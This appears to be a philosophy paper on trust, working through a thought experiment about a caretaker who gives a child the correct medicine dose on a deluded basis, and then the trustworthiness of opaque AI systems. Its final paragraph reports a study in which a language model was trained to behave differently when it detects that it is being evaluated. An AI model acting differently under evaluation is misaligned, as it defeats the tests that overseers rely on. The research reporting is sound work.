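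### Acting on a fact and knowing it

The caretaker in version B correctly believes that three millilitres is the dose that will keep the girl well, which is an excellent reason for giving it. If something is wrong with her reason, it must be how she came to believe it. A debate about knowledge and action is relevant here, because some philosophers deny that a person can act on a fact she doesn't know.

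Hornsby, in *Knowledge and Abilities in Action*, is one of them. On her view, if something was a person's reason for acting, in the sense that she acted because it was so, then she knew it. Hornsby also endorses John Hyman's claim that someone knows a fact if and only if that fact can be her reason for doing something. The usual example is a skater whose friend wants him to stay near the edge of a pond. The friend tells him that the ice in the middle is thin, without having any idea whether it is. The ice happens to be thin, and the skater is right to keep to the edge. He does so because he believes the ice is thin, but it seems wrong to say that he does so because it is thin, since his friend would have told him the same thing if it had been thick.

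The skater resembles someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, most philosophers have agreed that a belief can be true and reasonable to hold but still fall short of knowledge because it is true by luck.

The caretaker who listens to her brother is in the skater's position. She gives three millilitres only because she believes it is the right dose, not because it is, since his voice would have been just as convincing if it had said five. Neither Hornsby's claim nor Hyman's is about trust, but they help to identify something this caretaker lacks, however much she loves the girl. She does not give three millilitres because the girl needs three.

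### Why the misread label is different

The caretaker who misread the label doesn't know the dose either, and she is as lucky as the skater. If trustworthiness required knowing the facts one acts on, the father should distrust her as much as he should distrust the caretaker who listens to her brother. Requiring only that the trustee's reasons be true would not help, because her belief about what the label says is false.

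| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is her reason for looking after the girl a good one? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is she right about the dose? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does she know that the dose is right? | Yes | No | No |
| Would she change the dose if the father showed her a new prescription? | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |

Versions B and C differ only in the last row. This suggests that the father worries less about the caretaker's false belief itself than about what it would take to change it.

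The case of a fourth caretaker supports this. She loves the girl, read the doctor's sheet correctly on her first day, and knows that the dose is three millilitres. But she never reconsiders anything she has settled. If the doctor changed the dose to four, she would go on giving three, however patiently he and the father explained the change. All her present beliefs about the medicine are true and well founded, yet the father would surely be alarmed to learn that she would never revise them. A false belief is therefore not necessary for his distrust, and version C shows that it is not sufficient.

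Version B also has a milder form, in which the caretaker would take the doctor's word over her brother's. If the father showed her a new prescription, she would decide that her brother had made a mistake and give the new dose. She might never stop believing that her brother speaks to her, but her belief about the dose would respond to evidence. The father might still find the arrangement eerie, but he would have the same remedy as in version C and would probably worry much less.

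When a child's health depends on a belief, responding to evidence includes looking for it as well as accepting correction. A caretaker who guessed the dose on her first day might happily correct it if told to, but the father would still be furious with her for guessing. Hornsby makes a similar point about abilities. Someone who is able to get home from work picks up the beliefs she needs along the way, such as where the bus is, and so can keep track of where she is going. Looking after a sick child is an ability of this kind. The caretaker in version B gives the right dose every day without keeping track of what the girl needs.

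The good-reasons condition is more plausible when it takes this into account. It then requires the trustee to find out the relevant facts in a sensible way, act on them, and be ready to act differently if they change. The caretaker who misread the label meets this condition except for one slip. The original caretaker in version B does not meet it, unless she would listen to someone other than her brother.

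### Carers whose beliefs the trustor rejects

People often trust others whose deepest reasons they think are false. An atheist may trust a nurse who believes that God called her to look after the sick. The revised condition allows this, and a theory that ruled it out would be hard to accept. The nurse's faith explains why she became a nurse, but she still uses the chart and talks to her patient to learn what the patient needs. If she came to believe that prayer made insulin unnecessary, the atheist would stop trusting her with insulin, and so would most people who share her religion.

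Arpaly's discussion of Huckleberry Finn shows that the beliefs people profess can be a poor guide to the reasons they respond to. Huck thinks that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes, he can't. On Arpaly's reading, his time on the raft has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, and this stops him, although he never draws the conclusion and thinks of himself as a bad boy. She compares him to a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness but loses sleep helping his classmates. Someone who knew only what Huck and the student believed would trust them less than they deserve.

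This defence of the religious nurse makes version A harder to explain. The caretaker who believes in the prophet also learns what the girl needs from the doctor's sheet, and would change the dose as soon as the doctor did. If the nurse's calling doesn't matter as long as she responds to her patient's needs, it isn't clear why the caretaker's belief in the prophet should matter.

A good-reasons theorist could reply that the nurse cares about her patient's pain in itself, while the caretaker cares only about the prophet's pain. This is true of most religious nurses, but a theorist who says it is explaining version A by the caretaker's lack of goodwill, as Baier and Jones do. The reply is also false of Kelsall's devout Christian, who has no particular goodwill towards the beggar she helps, yet even an atheist beggar could trust her.

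The theorist could instead accept that the caretaker in version A is trustworthy with the medicine. This is probably the better choice. The father can still be hurt that she never cared about his daughter, but that does not give him a reason to doubt how she decides on the dose.

### Whether the condition asks too much

Hardly anyone who gives a child medicine could explain how it works, and people constantly trust strangers without knowing their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions strangers in criticizing the goodwill account, and reports the worry that some other theories moralize trust by requiring a moral motive. The good-reasons condition avoids both problems. A stranger who gives directions may be bored or want to be left alone, but the traveller only has to expect that the stranger points left because the station is on the left.

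The trustee does not need to understand very much either. A caretaker who follows the sheet gives three millilitres because the doctor prescribed it, which is a good reason even if she doesn't understand the pharmacology. Nor does she need a separate reason for each movement of her hands. Hornsby points out that people don't lift their right leg while walking because they know it is time to, and that a dancer may perform a routine long after forgetting the details of the steps she learned. Similarly, a nurse who finds a vein by feel can be responding to the patient's arm without being able to say how.

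The father did not have to investigate the caretaker's reasons before trusting her. Hieronymi suggests that trust may be a default. People may not need grounds for thinking that others are trustworthy, as long as they have no grounds for doubting it. If so, people would rarely think about the condition until they made a discovery like the father's.

The condition is harder to defend in the case of the cook who takes her recipes from her late grandmother. She presumably tastes the sauce, and tasting is a way of responding to good reasons. But if she never tasted anything and the food were still superb, her guests would go on eating it. The theorist could say that the condition matters more when more is at stake, but we would expect that if the condition were really about risk.

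### Two caretakers who would always do the same thing

A risk theorist can go further and argue that responsiveness to reasons may just be reliability across a wider range of situations. The caretaker in version C would respond to a new prescription in the sense that she would give the right dose if the doctor changed it.

The two are not quite the same, because a risk theorist weighs each situation by how likely it is. If the doctor were certain never to change the dose, the way the caretaker would respond to a change would not affect the monthly chance of failure. But it would still be true that she would not respond. In a related proposal, Fearnley holds that a person deserves praise for doing the right thing only if she would also do it for the right reasons in a range of other situations. She selects those situations by how normal they are, not by how close they are to what actually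 happened. A change of dose is normal for a child with epilepsy, so by a similar standard for trust, a caretaker who would ignore one falls short now, even if none is coming.

Fearnley's standard also requires more than good conduct in all these situations. The grocer in Arpaly's invisible-hand world might charge fair prices whatever happened, but never for the right reasons. To test whether that extra requirement matters for trust, we need to compare two people who would behave the same way in every situation but have different reasons.

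Ruth and Nora both love the girl, but Ruth relies on the doctor's sheet and on watching how the girl is doing, while Nora listens to her dead brother. They would give exactly the same care in every possible situation. If the doctor changed the dose, Nora would hear the new one from her brother that morning. If the pharmacy sent a bottle at double strength, she would hear him tell her to give half as much. If the girl vomited after taking her medicine, he would tell Nora to do what Ruth would do. The earlier case of a harmless, lifelong delusion made the chance of failure equal, but this case also makes the care the same in situations that have no chance of occurring.

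Such a perfect match needs an explanation, and it matters a good deal which one is correct. Perhaps Nora takes in the sheet and the girl's condition without realizing it, and then hears her own conclusions in her brother's voice. If so, she is rather like Huck, because she responds to the right facts and is mistaken only about how she does it. A good-reasons theorist should call her trustworthy, and a father who understood this could reasonably let her continue.

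Or suppose the doctor has hidden a speaker in the kitchen and reads Nora the instructions each morning in her brother's voice. Her care still follows the girl's needs perfectly, but only because the doctor keeps track of them. We would naturally say that the father trusts the doctor to decide the dose and trusts Nora only to give it. This version of the caretaker case is the closest to Arpaly's invisible hand, and in it there does seem to be a difference between Nora and Ruth.

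The remaining possibility is that the voice is always right and nothing explains why. The philosopher Laurence BonJour described a similar case in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour argues that Norman doesn't know this, because from his own point of view it is an accident that his belief is true. Those who think reliability is enough for knowledge can disagree. But if BonJour is right, Nora doesn't know the dose, and if Hornsby and Hyman are also right, its being the right dose can't be her reason for giving it. It can be Ruth's reason, so the two would differ in why they act but never in the care they give.

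It is less clear that this difference should matter to the father. A good thermometer would show the right temperature in any weather, but, as Hieronymi's example reminds us, perfect accuracy is not the same as deserving trust. Unlike a thermometer, Ruth can answer the father's questions and think them through with him, such as why she waited before repeating a dose or whether the medicine is making his daughter drowsy. Nora would answer that her brother had told her what to do. But a risk theorist can treat talking about the medicine as one more task, at which Nora is less reliable than Ruth. If Nora's brother also gave her the right answers, Ruth's advantage would disappear here too.

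The only remaining difference would be that Ruth deserves credit for getting the dose right and Nora only for wanting to. A father might reasonably prefer to owe his daughter's health to Ruth, but this is a weak reason to stop Nora from giving the medicine. In version B he had a better reason, because he could not be sure that anything he or the doctor said would change what the caretaker did. Nora would always follow the doctor's orders, even though she would think they came from her brother.

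## Distrust, or only the absence of trust

The puzzle about version B depends on the assumption that the father distrusts the caretaker, but the story establishes only that he stops trusting her. He might distrust her, or he might have suspended his trust without going that far, or begun to see her as someone he has to manage and can't hold to account. How much a theory of trust has to explain depends on which of these descriptions is right.

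### What distrust involves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jason D'Cruz's 2019 definition of distrust. On this definition, one distrusts a person if one tends to withdraw from relying on her because one sees her as malevolent, incompetent or lacking integrity, in a matter where one has expectations about how she ought to act. The caretaker in version B is neither malevolent nor dishonest, so if the father distrusts her, it must be because he sees her as incompetent.

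In *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz discusses a case of this kind. A nephew with a new law degree begs to represent his uncle in a difficult court case, and the uncle refuses because he thinks the nephew is too inexperienced, though he doesn't doubt his commitment. D'Cruz leaves open whether this alone is distrust. He thinks it would be if the uncle also felt that the nephew ought to know better what he can handle, since lawyers have a duty to know the limits of their expertise.

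The caretaker also took on a job without knowing her limits, because she wrongly thinks she has a way of finding out the dose. But her delusion keeps her from seeing this, so it would be harsh to accuse her of neglecting a duty. If distrust of someone's competence requires a fault like the nephew's, the father has no grounds for it. It is also hard to name a vice in the caretaker, and according to Metapsychology's review of Hawley's *How To Be Trustworthy*, Hawley holds that being untrustworthy is a vice of character but being unreliable need not be.

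Distrust also tends to spread from one task to others. D'Cruz points out that someone who distrusts a person with the wiring in his house probably suspects that she doesn't know what she can and can't do, so he will hesitate to believe her when she says she can do the plumbing. Doubts about a person's goodwill spread further. So the father probably distrusts the caretaker if he starts to worry about the bath, the stairs and strangers at the door. If he takes over the measuring and happily leaves everything else to her, his attitude looks too narrow for distrust.

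### Losing the grounds for trust

People can also lose trust in someone without coming to distrust them. D'Cruz imagines learning that a person with a solid record had no feasible option but to be reliable. Her record then no longer shows that she is trustworthy, but it doesn't show that she is untrustworthy either. One might reasonably become agnostic about her trustworthiness, and even go on relying on her.

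Paul Faulkner disagrees. He thinks that people who can no longer take someone's conduct for granted are left with distrust, not just a lack of trust. The father did take the caretaker's conduct for granted. But D'Cruz's example is a good reply, because it removes evidence in someone's favour, which is different from adding evidence against them.

The example fits version A quite well, because two years of doses given on time are no longer evidence that the caretaker cares about the girl. In this version, however, the father not only loses that evidence but also learns that the caretaker does not care about her.

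Agnosticism is a stranger description of the father's attitude in version B, where there is no extra risk. People who are agnostic about someone usually wait to learn more, but the father already knows where the caretaker gets the dose, how she feels about his daughter and how likely she is to fail. If he still withholds his trust, it can't be for lack of information.

D'Cruz notes that people also sometimes decline to make something a matter of trust because doing so would impose on the other person, however trustworthy she is. The father could decide that it is unfair to make a woman with a serious mental illness responsible for preventing a child's seizures. He could then reasonably withhold trust from someone he knew deserved it. But he would be doing so out of consideration for the caretaker, whereas the father in the story is alarmed.

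### Managing the caretaker

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson 1962) describes a change of attitude closer to the father's. Strawson begins with how much people care about one another's intentions. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings belong to what Strawson calls the participant attitude, which people take towards those they deal with as responsible adults. He contrasts this with the objective attitude, which means seeing a person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained" and leaves room for fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not for resentment or gratitude. We can talk and even negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can only pretend to reason with him.

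Strawson's account of excuses separates version B from version C. Some excuses, such as "He didn't know", make resentment inappropriate on one occasion but leave the participant attitude in place. The caretaker who misread the label has an excuse of this kind. The father may be annoyed with her, and in being annoyed he treats her as responsible. Other pleas are reasons to give up the participant attitude, wholly or partly. One of Strawson's examples is a person whose "picture of reality is pure fantasy". The caretaker who believes she takes dictation from a dead man has such a picture, at least of where the dose comes from.

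In 1994, Richard Holton used Strawson's distinction to define trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holton thinks that to trust someone is to rely on her while taking the participant attitude, which here includes being ready to feel betrayed. Suppose the brother says nothing one morning and the caretaker gives no medicine. The father would be horrified, but he would hardly feel betrayed, any more than if she had collapsed with a fever. He might well feel betrayed if she had missed the dose because she was chatting on the phone. So on Holton's account, the father can stop trusting the caretaker with the dose without distrusting her, while still relying on her to give the right one.

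Hawley objects that people can take the participant attitude and rely on someone without trusting her. A man might rely on his partner to cook every night although she has made clear that she doesn't want this to be a matter of trust. This shows that Holton's conditions are not enough for trust, but to explain the father's reaction he needs only the participant attitude to be necessary. Marušić (2017), in *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, revises the account so that trust is a belief held from the participant stance, and reliance is an action that the belief can support. The father could then lose his trust while still believing that the girl will get her medicine, because he would no longer hold that belief from the participant stance.

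The father's shift need not be complete. Strawson says that the two attitudes are not altogether exclusive, and that a person may be incapacitated for ordinary relationships in only some respects. The father can argue with the caretaker about bedtimes, thank her for sitting up with his daughter and resent it if she lies to him about money, even though he works around her when it comes to the dose.

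The description is less convincing for version A. The father is hurt to learn that the caretaker never cared about his daughter, and being hurt by someone's indifference is a participant reaction. He may waver, feeling hurt when he thinks of her as a member of the household and sorry for her when he thinks of her as ill. Strawson also says that people feel grateful for a benefit if the other person meant it out of goodwill, but not if it was a side effect of a plan with some other aim. This caretaker works hard at keeping the girl healthy, so the girl's health is not a side effect, but she does it for the prophet, and the father may not know whether to thank her.

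Strawson admits that people sometimes take the objective attitude towards normal adults, as a refuge from "the strains of involvement". The father could be doing the same. Measuring a bottle in secret is easier than asking the caretaker what she would do if her brother and the doctor disagreed. If she would listen to the doctor, the father can reason with her about the dose, and he has given up on her too soon.

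### When an apology is due

Hawley suggests a way to tell distrust from a low opinion of someone's reliability. As D'Cruz reports it, someone who learns that he has wrongly distrusted a person should feel remorse, apologize and ask for forgiveness. A mistake about reliability normally requires none of this. If I fail to notice that a friend is reliably sociable, I don't owe her an apology.

Suppose first that the caretaker in version B never had a delusion. A neighbour overheard her talking to her brother every morning and told the father that the brother was dead. In fact, the brother is alive, works as a pharmacist, and goes through the doctor's sheet with her on the phone. By the time the father learns this, he has been measuring the bottle for a month.

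The father surely owes the caretaker an apology, which suggests that he did more than revise an estimate. But he may not have distrusted her. He believed on a neighbour's word that she was out of touch with reality, and he stopped treating her as someone he could simply ask. He would owe her an apology for that even if he had never doubted her goodwill, integrity or skill. Hawley's test shows that he wronged her, but not whether he distrusted her or mistakenly shifted to the objective attitude.

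Now suppose the delusion was real but harmless. The father takes over the medicine. A few months later the doctor changes the dose, and the caretaker at once takes the doctor's word over her brother's. The father now knows she would have been safe all along. I doubt he owes her an apology for measuring the doses himself. He probably does owe her one if he checked up on her in secret or told the school not to let her collect the girl, because he was then treating her as a threat when she had done nothing to deserve it.

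In the original story the father does not have to wait to find this out, because the psychiatrist has already vouched for the caretaker. If he still distrusts her, and her love and reliability are enough to make her trustworthy, he already owes her an apology. Many fathers in his position would instead feel that they owed her thanks and a kind explanation. If so, they do not think of themselves as distrusting her.

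### Prejudice against people with mental illness

Some of the father's reaction may come from his picture of people with delusions and have little to do with this caretaker. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice leads people to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. This is a kind of epistemic injustice, which harms a person as someone who can know things and tell others about them. In *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, Crichton, Carel and Kidd argue that people with mental disorders are even more vulnerable to epistemic injustice than people with physical illnesses. Crichton (2014) adds in *Epistemic Injustice in Psychiatry* that physical illness is more likely to attract sympathy and admiration, while psychiatric patients often evoke fear.

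Brent Kious and colleagues have argued that epistemic injustice does not matter in psychiatry, and Spencer, Kidd and Harris (2023) reply that psychiatrists should take it seriously. The dispute concerns clinicians, but the father also has to decide how much one delusion should count against everything else a person says. He can doubt that the caretaker's brother dictates the dose without doing her an injustice, because that belief is false, but he would do her one if he also stopped believing her when she told him that his daughter had felt dizzy at school. Strawson lists the "hopeless schizophrenic" among the people who call for the objective attitude, and a father who reasoned from a diagnosis in that way would discount far more about the caretaker than her delusion warrants.

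Prejudice could also explain why the father's unease survives the psychiatrist's assurances. D'Cruz takes two observations about distrust from Karen Jones. People can sincerely believe that someone is trustworthy and still be anxiously unwilling to rely on her, and distrust easily spreads from one striking case to a whole group. It can also spread from a group to an individual, as when frightening stories about the mentally ill lead someone to distrust a woman who has never missed a dose. D'Cruz also warns that unfounded distrust can confirm itself, because a person who finds she can't earn trust has less reason to try. If the father hovers over the caretaker every evening, she might eventually take less care in her work.

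To see how much of the reaction is prejudice, we can take the mental illness out of the story. Suppose the caretaker is sane but superstitious. She loves the girl, and each morning she finds the dose by holding a pendulum over a row of numbers. The pendulum has always stopped at three. The father would be just as shaken, and probably angrier, since he could expect her to know better. Prejudice against people with mental illness can't explain his reaction to this caretaker.

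Suppose instead that the caretaker's illness is physical. She reads the doctor's sheet every day but has a heart condition, which is as likely to make her miss a dose as the delusion is. The father would ask a neighbour to be on call, but he would not say that he had stopped trusting the caretaker. Crichton would expect him to be more sympathetic, which may explain part of the difference. But a heart condition also has no effect on how she decides what to give, and the pendulum example suggests that this matters too.

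The counterexample therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. If prejudice accounted for the whole reaction, the father would be unreasonable, and version B would not threaten any theory of trust. The pendulum case shows that some of the reaction remains without the illness, but not how much. Readers who feel strongly about the dead brother could check whether they feel as strongly about the pendulum.

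### What a theory has to explain

If the father reasonably distrusts the caretaker in version B, a motives theorist has to find a fault in her, even though she loves the child and has never given a wrong dose. The most plausible fault is incompetence, but this is convincing mainly in cases where she would ignore a new prescription.

A theorist has an easier task if the father has only suspended his trust. The puzzle's fourth claim is then false, and the other three can all be true as long as it is sometimes reasonable to withhold trust from someone known to deserve it. D'Cruz's remark about imposing on people shows that it is. The theorist must still explain why this father withholds his trust, but can do so by identifying a missing condition of trust, without showing that the caretaker deserves to be thought badly of.

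The objective attitude supplies such a condition, that people can trust someone in a matter only if they can hold her to account for it. Cogley could easily add this to his theory, since he already thinks that the trustee owes the trustor something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "trustworthy" in a thin sense, in which a person is trustworthy for me if and only if I can trust her. In that sense, the caretaker is not trustworthy for the father about the dose, and reliability and a good motive are not enough to make her so. But her motive would play no part in this explanation, so a motives theorist who gave it would be borrowing from Holton.

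This condition also suggests why it matters whether the caretaker responds to good reasons. Holding someone to account for the dose means expecting her to listen when told that it is wrong. The father can expect that of the caretaker who misread the label, and of a caretaker who hears her brother's voice but would take the doctor's word over his. He can therefore trust either of them with the medicine, even though the second is deluded. Similarly, guests can trust the cook who follows her late grandmother's recipes, as long as she would leave out the nuts if one of them told her about an allergy.

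## AI systems whose reasons cannot be read

The father can ask the caretaker where she gets the dose, but people who use an AI system often have nobody to ask. A hospital may know that its software finds tumours well, even though the engineers who built it can't explain why it flagged a particular scan. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A system has training opacity if experts can't tell how the training data produced its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. It has inference opacity if they can't tell why a given input leads to a given output. The father's discovery concerns something like inference opacity, because he learns why eight o'clock leads to three millilitres.

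In 2025 three philosophers debated in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* whether anyone can reasonably trust an opaque system.

### Baron's case for trusting opaque systems

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, disputes the common view that AI must be explainable before anyone can trust it. He accepts that the view is plausible for some notions of trust, but argues that those notions don't suit AI and that explainability isn't necessary for the ones that do. He concludes that it isn't necessary for any trust in AI that matters.

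In the ABC interview, Baron calls the first group of notions strong and the second moderate. The strong notions involve goodwill or moral commitment. A cat owner who expects a friend to look after the cat out of goodwill needs some understanding of why the friend acts, so the expectation includes a kind of explanation. An AI system could meet that expectation only if it had a mind capable of goodwill, and Baron thinks it quite implausible that current systems have one. Explaining a system that lacks such a mind would not make it suitable for this kind of trust.

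One of Baron's moderate notions is the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes. Baron thinks that people partly decide to adopt this attitude, and that a long record of good performance can make it reasonable. Another moderate notion is giving something discretion, as people do when they grant a lawyer power of attorney. Someone who gives an AI system discretion expects it to work as it should, much as a driver does with a car under warranty. If the car breaks down, the manufacturer may have wronged the driver, but the car hasn't.

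All of this is based on reliance, which for Baron depends on how accurate a system is and whether it stays accurate when circumstances change. A hospital can compare a system's diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have, and repeat the comparison in another country, without looking inside the system. Baron imagines finding an alien device that is very good at recommending recipes. Once enough of its recipes had turned out well, it would be fine to rely on the device, even if explaining it were impossible in principle. An explanation would make relying on it easier, but he does not think one is required.

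Baron's argument uses one example with a motive, the cat-sitter, and one without, the alien device. The caretaker who takes dictation from her brother fits neither model. The father knows that she has goodwill, and her clean record does not reassure him. He wants to know whether the dose depends on what his daughter needs. People can ask a similar question about a machine with no mind, such as whether a tumour detector is responding to tumours. Baron's division may therefore leave out a notion of trust that suits AI and for which the source of the output matters.

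Baron could answer that tests can settle this question too. If a hospital varies the circumstances widely and the system still diagnoses correctly, its answers evidently depend on the disease. Similarly, the doctor might prescribe a harmless vitamin and change the amount every week, and the father could check whether the amounts the brother dictated changed to match. He would learn what he most needs to know without understanding anything about the delusion, but only for the kinds of change that he and the doctor had thought to test.

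### Fan's objection and Robertson's reply

According to Robertson, Baron holds that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning good enough evidence from past cases. In *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*, Ning Fan replies that the opacity of these systems disqualifies them as objects of trust. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan thinks.

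Past cases provide a sound inductive basis only if they are like future cases in the ways that matter, and someone who doesn't know how a system works may not know which ways those are. This seems to be the best reason to side with Fan, and medicine provides a real example.

In the 1990s, researchers compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the episode in 2015. The most accurate method was a neural network, which nobody could read. It scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 means guesswork, while a simpler statistical method scored 0.77. But another system, whose rules people could read, had learned from the same data that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been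 sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Sending these patients home as low-risk cases would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

The researchers decided the neural network was too risky to use, because it might have learned the same rule, as well as other bad rules that nobody had noticed. Further tests on records from the same hospitals would not have helped, because the rule about asthma gave accurate predictions there.

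This counts against trusting an opaque system just because its record is good. But Baron can say that the inductive basis was unsound, because the hospitals were going to use the predictions in circumstances unlike those that had produced the data. He can add that knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma revealed the danger, and that doctors had this knowledge without looking inside the network. That seems right, but then a sound inductive basis requires some idea of what the past successes depended on. Fan's conclusion is too strong if people can get that idea without looking inside the system. The alien device is a misleading example if people have no idea what its past successes depended on.

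One common defence of opaque systems is that people are opaque too. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) points out that we trust other people in every sense of the word, and concludes that trust "does not demand transparency, and arguably never has". Thomas Mitchell, also in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues more modestly that a system's opacity should not entirely prevent us from trusting it. He leaves other objections to trusting AI open.

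The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Before his discovery, the father couldn't observe the caretaker's reasons, but he knew that people who give a child three millilitres of medicine have usually read the prescription. Users of AI systems have less of this background knowledge to rely on, because these systems don't always fail in the ways people do. Pritchard mentions systems that accurately describe one image and then fail completely on another that looks identical to people.

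### Reliance without trust

Some philosophers think nobody can trust an AI system, explainable or not. Hatherley argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that AI systems are not appropriate objects of trust if trust between people requires the right kind of motivation. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* reaches a similar conclusion, which Durán and Pozzi (2025) set out in detail in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. Ryan argues that AI systems have neither the goodwill nor the moral responsibility that many accounts of trust require. They can satisfy an account that requires only a judgement that the trustee will perform, but Ryan thinks this is merely reliance. He suggests replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

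If Hatherley and Ryan are right, an AI system can't lose people's trust in the way the caretaker lost the father's, because any trust they had in it was a mistake. Mainz (2023) objects in *Medical AI* that Hatherley's conclusion does not follow from every philosophical account of trust between agents. Kelp and Simion, whose account covers artefacts, add in *Trustworthy AI* that people ordinarily think they trust their own car and distrust a neighbour's battered one. A theory that implies people are wrong about this has to explain why the mistake is so common.

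*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) points out that restricting trust to agents also limits our ability to distrust things that are not agents. Suppose a patient learns that an accurate diagnostic system has been guessing her illness from her postcode. On a restrictive account, she can't say that she distrusts the system, only that it is unreliable, which may not be true.

Much of Durán and Pozzi's paper concerns how people can justify relying on an AI system. One way is to make the system transparent. Another, which they call computational reliabilism, is to look for indicators of reliability without opening the system. These include technical robustness, the scientific knowledge built into the system, and whether other scientists have tested and debated its results. For example, researchers were able to debate a result from BenevolentAI's system without opening it. The system had identified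 the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase certain infections in some patients, and the team using the system became more cautious about recommending it for them.

Developers often explain an opaque system by building a second, simpler one that imitates it, but the second system may be biased or leave something out, so it needs checking too, a problem Durán and Pozzi call a transparency regress. *Justifiability and AI* mentions the related complaint that such explanations merely rationalize decisions after the fact. Indicators of reliability can also mislead. A system that classifies one cancer patient as healthy may still count as reliable overall, and when only a few indicators are available, people may give each one too much weight. The father was in a similar position, with only the caretaker's record and the girl's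 good health as indicators.

Pritchard argues that generative AI fails as a source of information in two ways. First, like the creationist teacher, it does not believe the information it gives. Pritchard thinks it doesn't understand its output either, so it can't be trusted as a person can, any more than a thermometer can. Second, people can also trust objects, such as parachutes, but for Pritchard these have to be safe, not just reliable. A parachute that opens 99% of the time might come close to failing even when it opens. Similarly, generative AI is usually accurate but sometimes invents facts and references. Pritchard takes this as a sign that it is indifferent to truth and could easily have been wrong where it was right.

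Part of his evidence is that these systems usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user challenges it. The worry about the caretaker in version B is nearly the opposite, that she might give her brother's dose no matter what anyone told her. But a caretaker who changed the dose whenever anyone objected would be just as dangerous, so giving way easily is no sign of responding to reasons. Pritchard also claims that AI systems understand nothing, which he acknowledges is more controversial. How easily a system could go wrong presumably depends on the system and the task. He leaves open that later kinds of AI might be trustworthy, and he thinks users can already gain knowledge from generative AI if they check its output.

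Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, makes checking part of the definition of trust. On this view, trust is a measure of how efficient appropriate reliance is, rather than something added to reliance. The less someone has to monitor a system, the more she trusts it, and all reliance involves some trust. The father who measures the bottle every night would therefore still trust the caretaker, but less than before. If the psychiatrist's assurances led him to stop measuring, his trust would recover, even if he still felt uneasy.

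Ferrario intends the account for AI and does not claim that it captures trust between people. It usefully replaces an argument about the word "trust" with a question about how much checking a system needs. However, that depends partly on what might be wrong with the system, so users still have reason to care how it reaches its outputs.

### A bad reason and an unknown one

The father knows the caretaker's reason for giving three millilitres and thinks it is terrible, whereas the user of an opaque system doesn't know why it does what it does. Anyone who argues directly from the deluded caretaker to opaque AI overlooks this difference.

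Durán and Pozzi discuss an AI system that is closer to the caretaker. It predicts whether people are criminals from features such as the curvature of the mouth and the distance between the eyes, and they give its reported accuracy as 95%. They argue that a judge could not trust its outputs, because sentencing someone on the basis of facial features would violate the person's rights. As with the caretaker who listens to her brother, the basis of the output is known and is a bad one, since the distance between someone's eyes doesn't make them guilty of a crime. The judge can therefore object to the system without finding a wrong prediction.

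Unlike the father, the user of an opaque tumour detector does not know what it responds to. The detector may respond to the shape of the tumour, as it should, or to a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. If she withholds trust, she is more like someone who has not yet met the caretaker. Durán and Pozzi follow Hawley in holding that distrust, unlike a mere lack of trust, involves moral criticism. Not knowing how a system works gives the user no grounds to criticize it. She may have grounds to distrust the developers, though, if they could have found out how it worked but sold it without trying to. Baron also thinks that when people speak of trusting AI in the stronger senses, their trust properly belongs with the people who design and deploy it.

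Not knowing a system's reasons can still justify caution. The user of an opaque system is in the father's position before his discovery. She should allow for the possibility of a bad reason, but shouldn't treat it as established. In the earlier example with invented failure rates, one caretaker in a hundred was of the riskier kind, and a caretaker with a clean record had about a 2.5% chance of a failure over the next two years. If half of all caretakers were of the riskier kind, that chance would be about 11%, and a careful parent might want to check the doses. How cautious to be about opaque systems therefore depends on how often such systems work for bad reasons.

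Scale is another reason for caution. The caretaker's delusion puts one child at risk, but thousands of hospitals may use copies of the same system. A hidden fault could cause failures in all of them in the same week. A health service might reasonably demand more evidence about the system than a father would about a caretaker, even if the chance of failure in any one case were the same.

### Whether a system has reasons at all

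If Baron and Pritchard are right that current AI systems lack the relevant mental states, these systems have no motivating reasons, good or bad. The goodwill explanation of version A then doesn't apply to them, because failing to care about the right person requires an ability to care, which they would lack.

AI systems can have a fault like the one in version B even if they have no minds. In version B, the father is troubled that the dose depends on something unconnected with his daughter's needs. The rule about asthma was a similar fault, whether or not the system believed anything about asthma.

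Some experiments suggest that the comparison can go further. In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues further trained a large language model, a system trained to produce text, to behave differently in tests. They gave it documents saying that it adds type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, when someone is evaluating it but not in ordinary use. They then trained it to add the labels in test settings. The resulting model added them more often when given cues that it was being tested.

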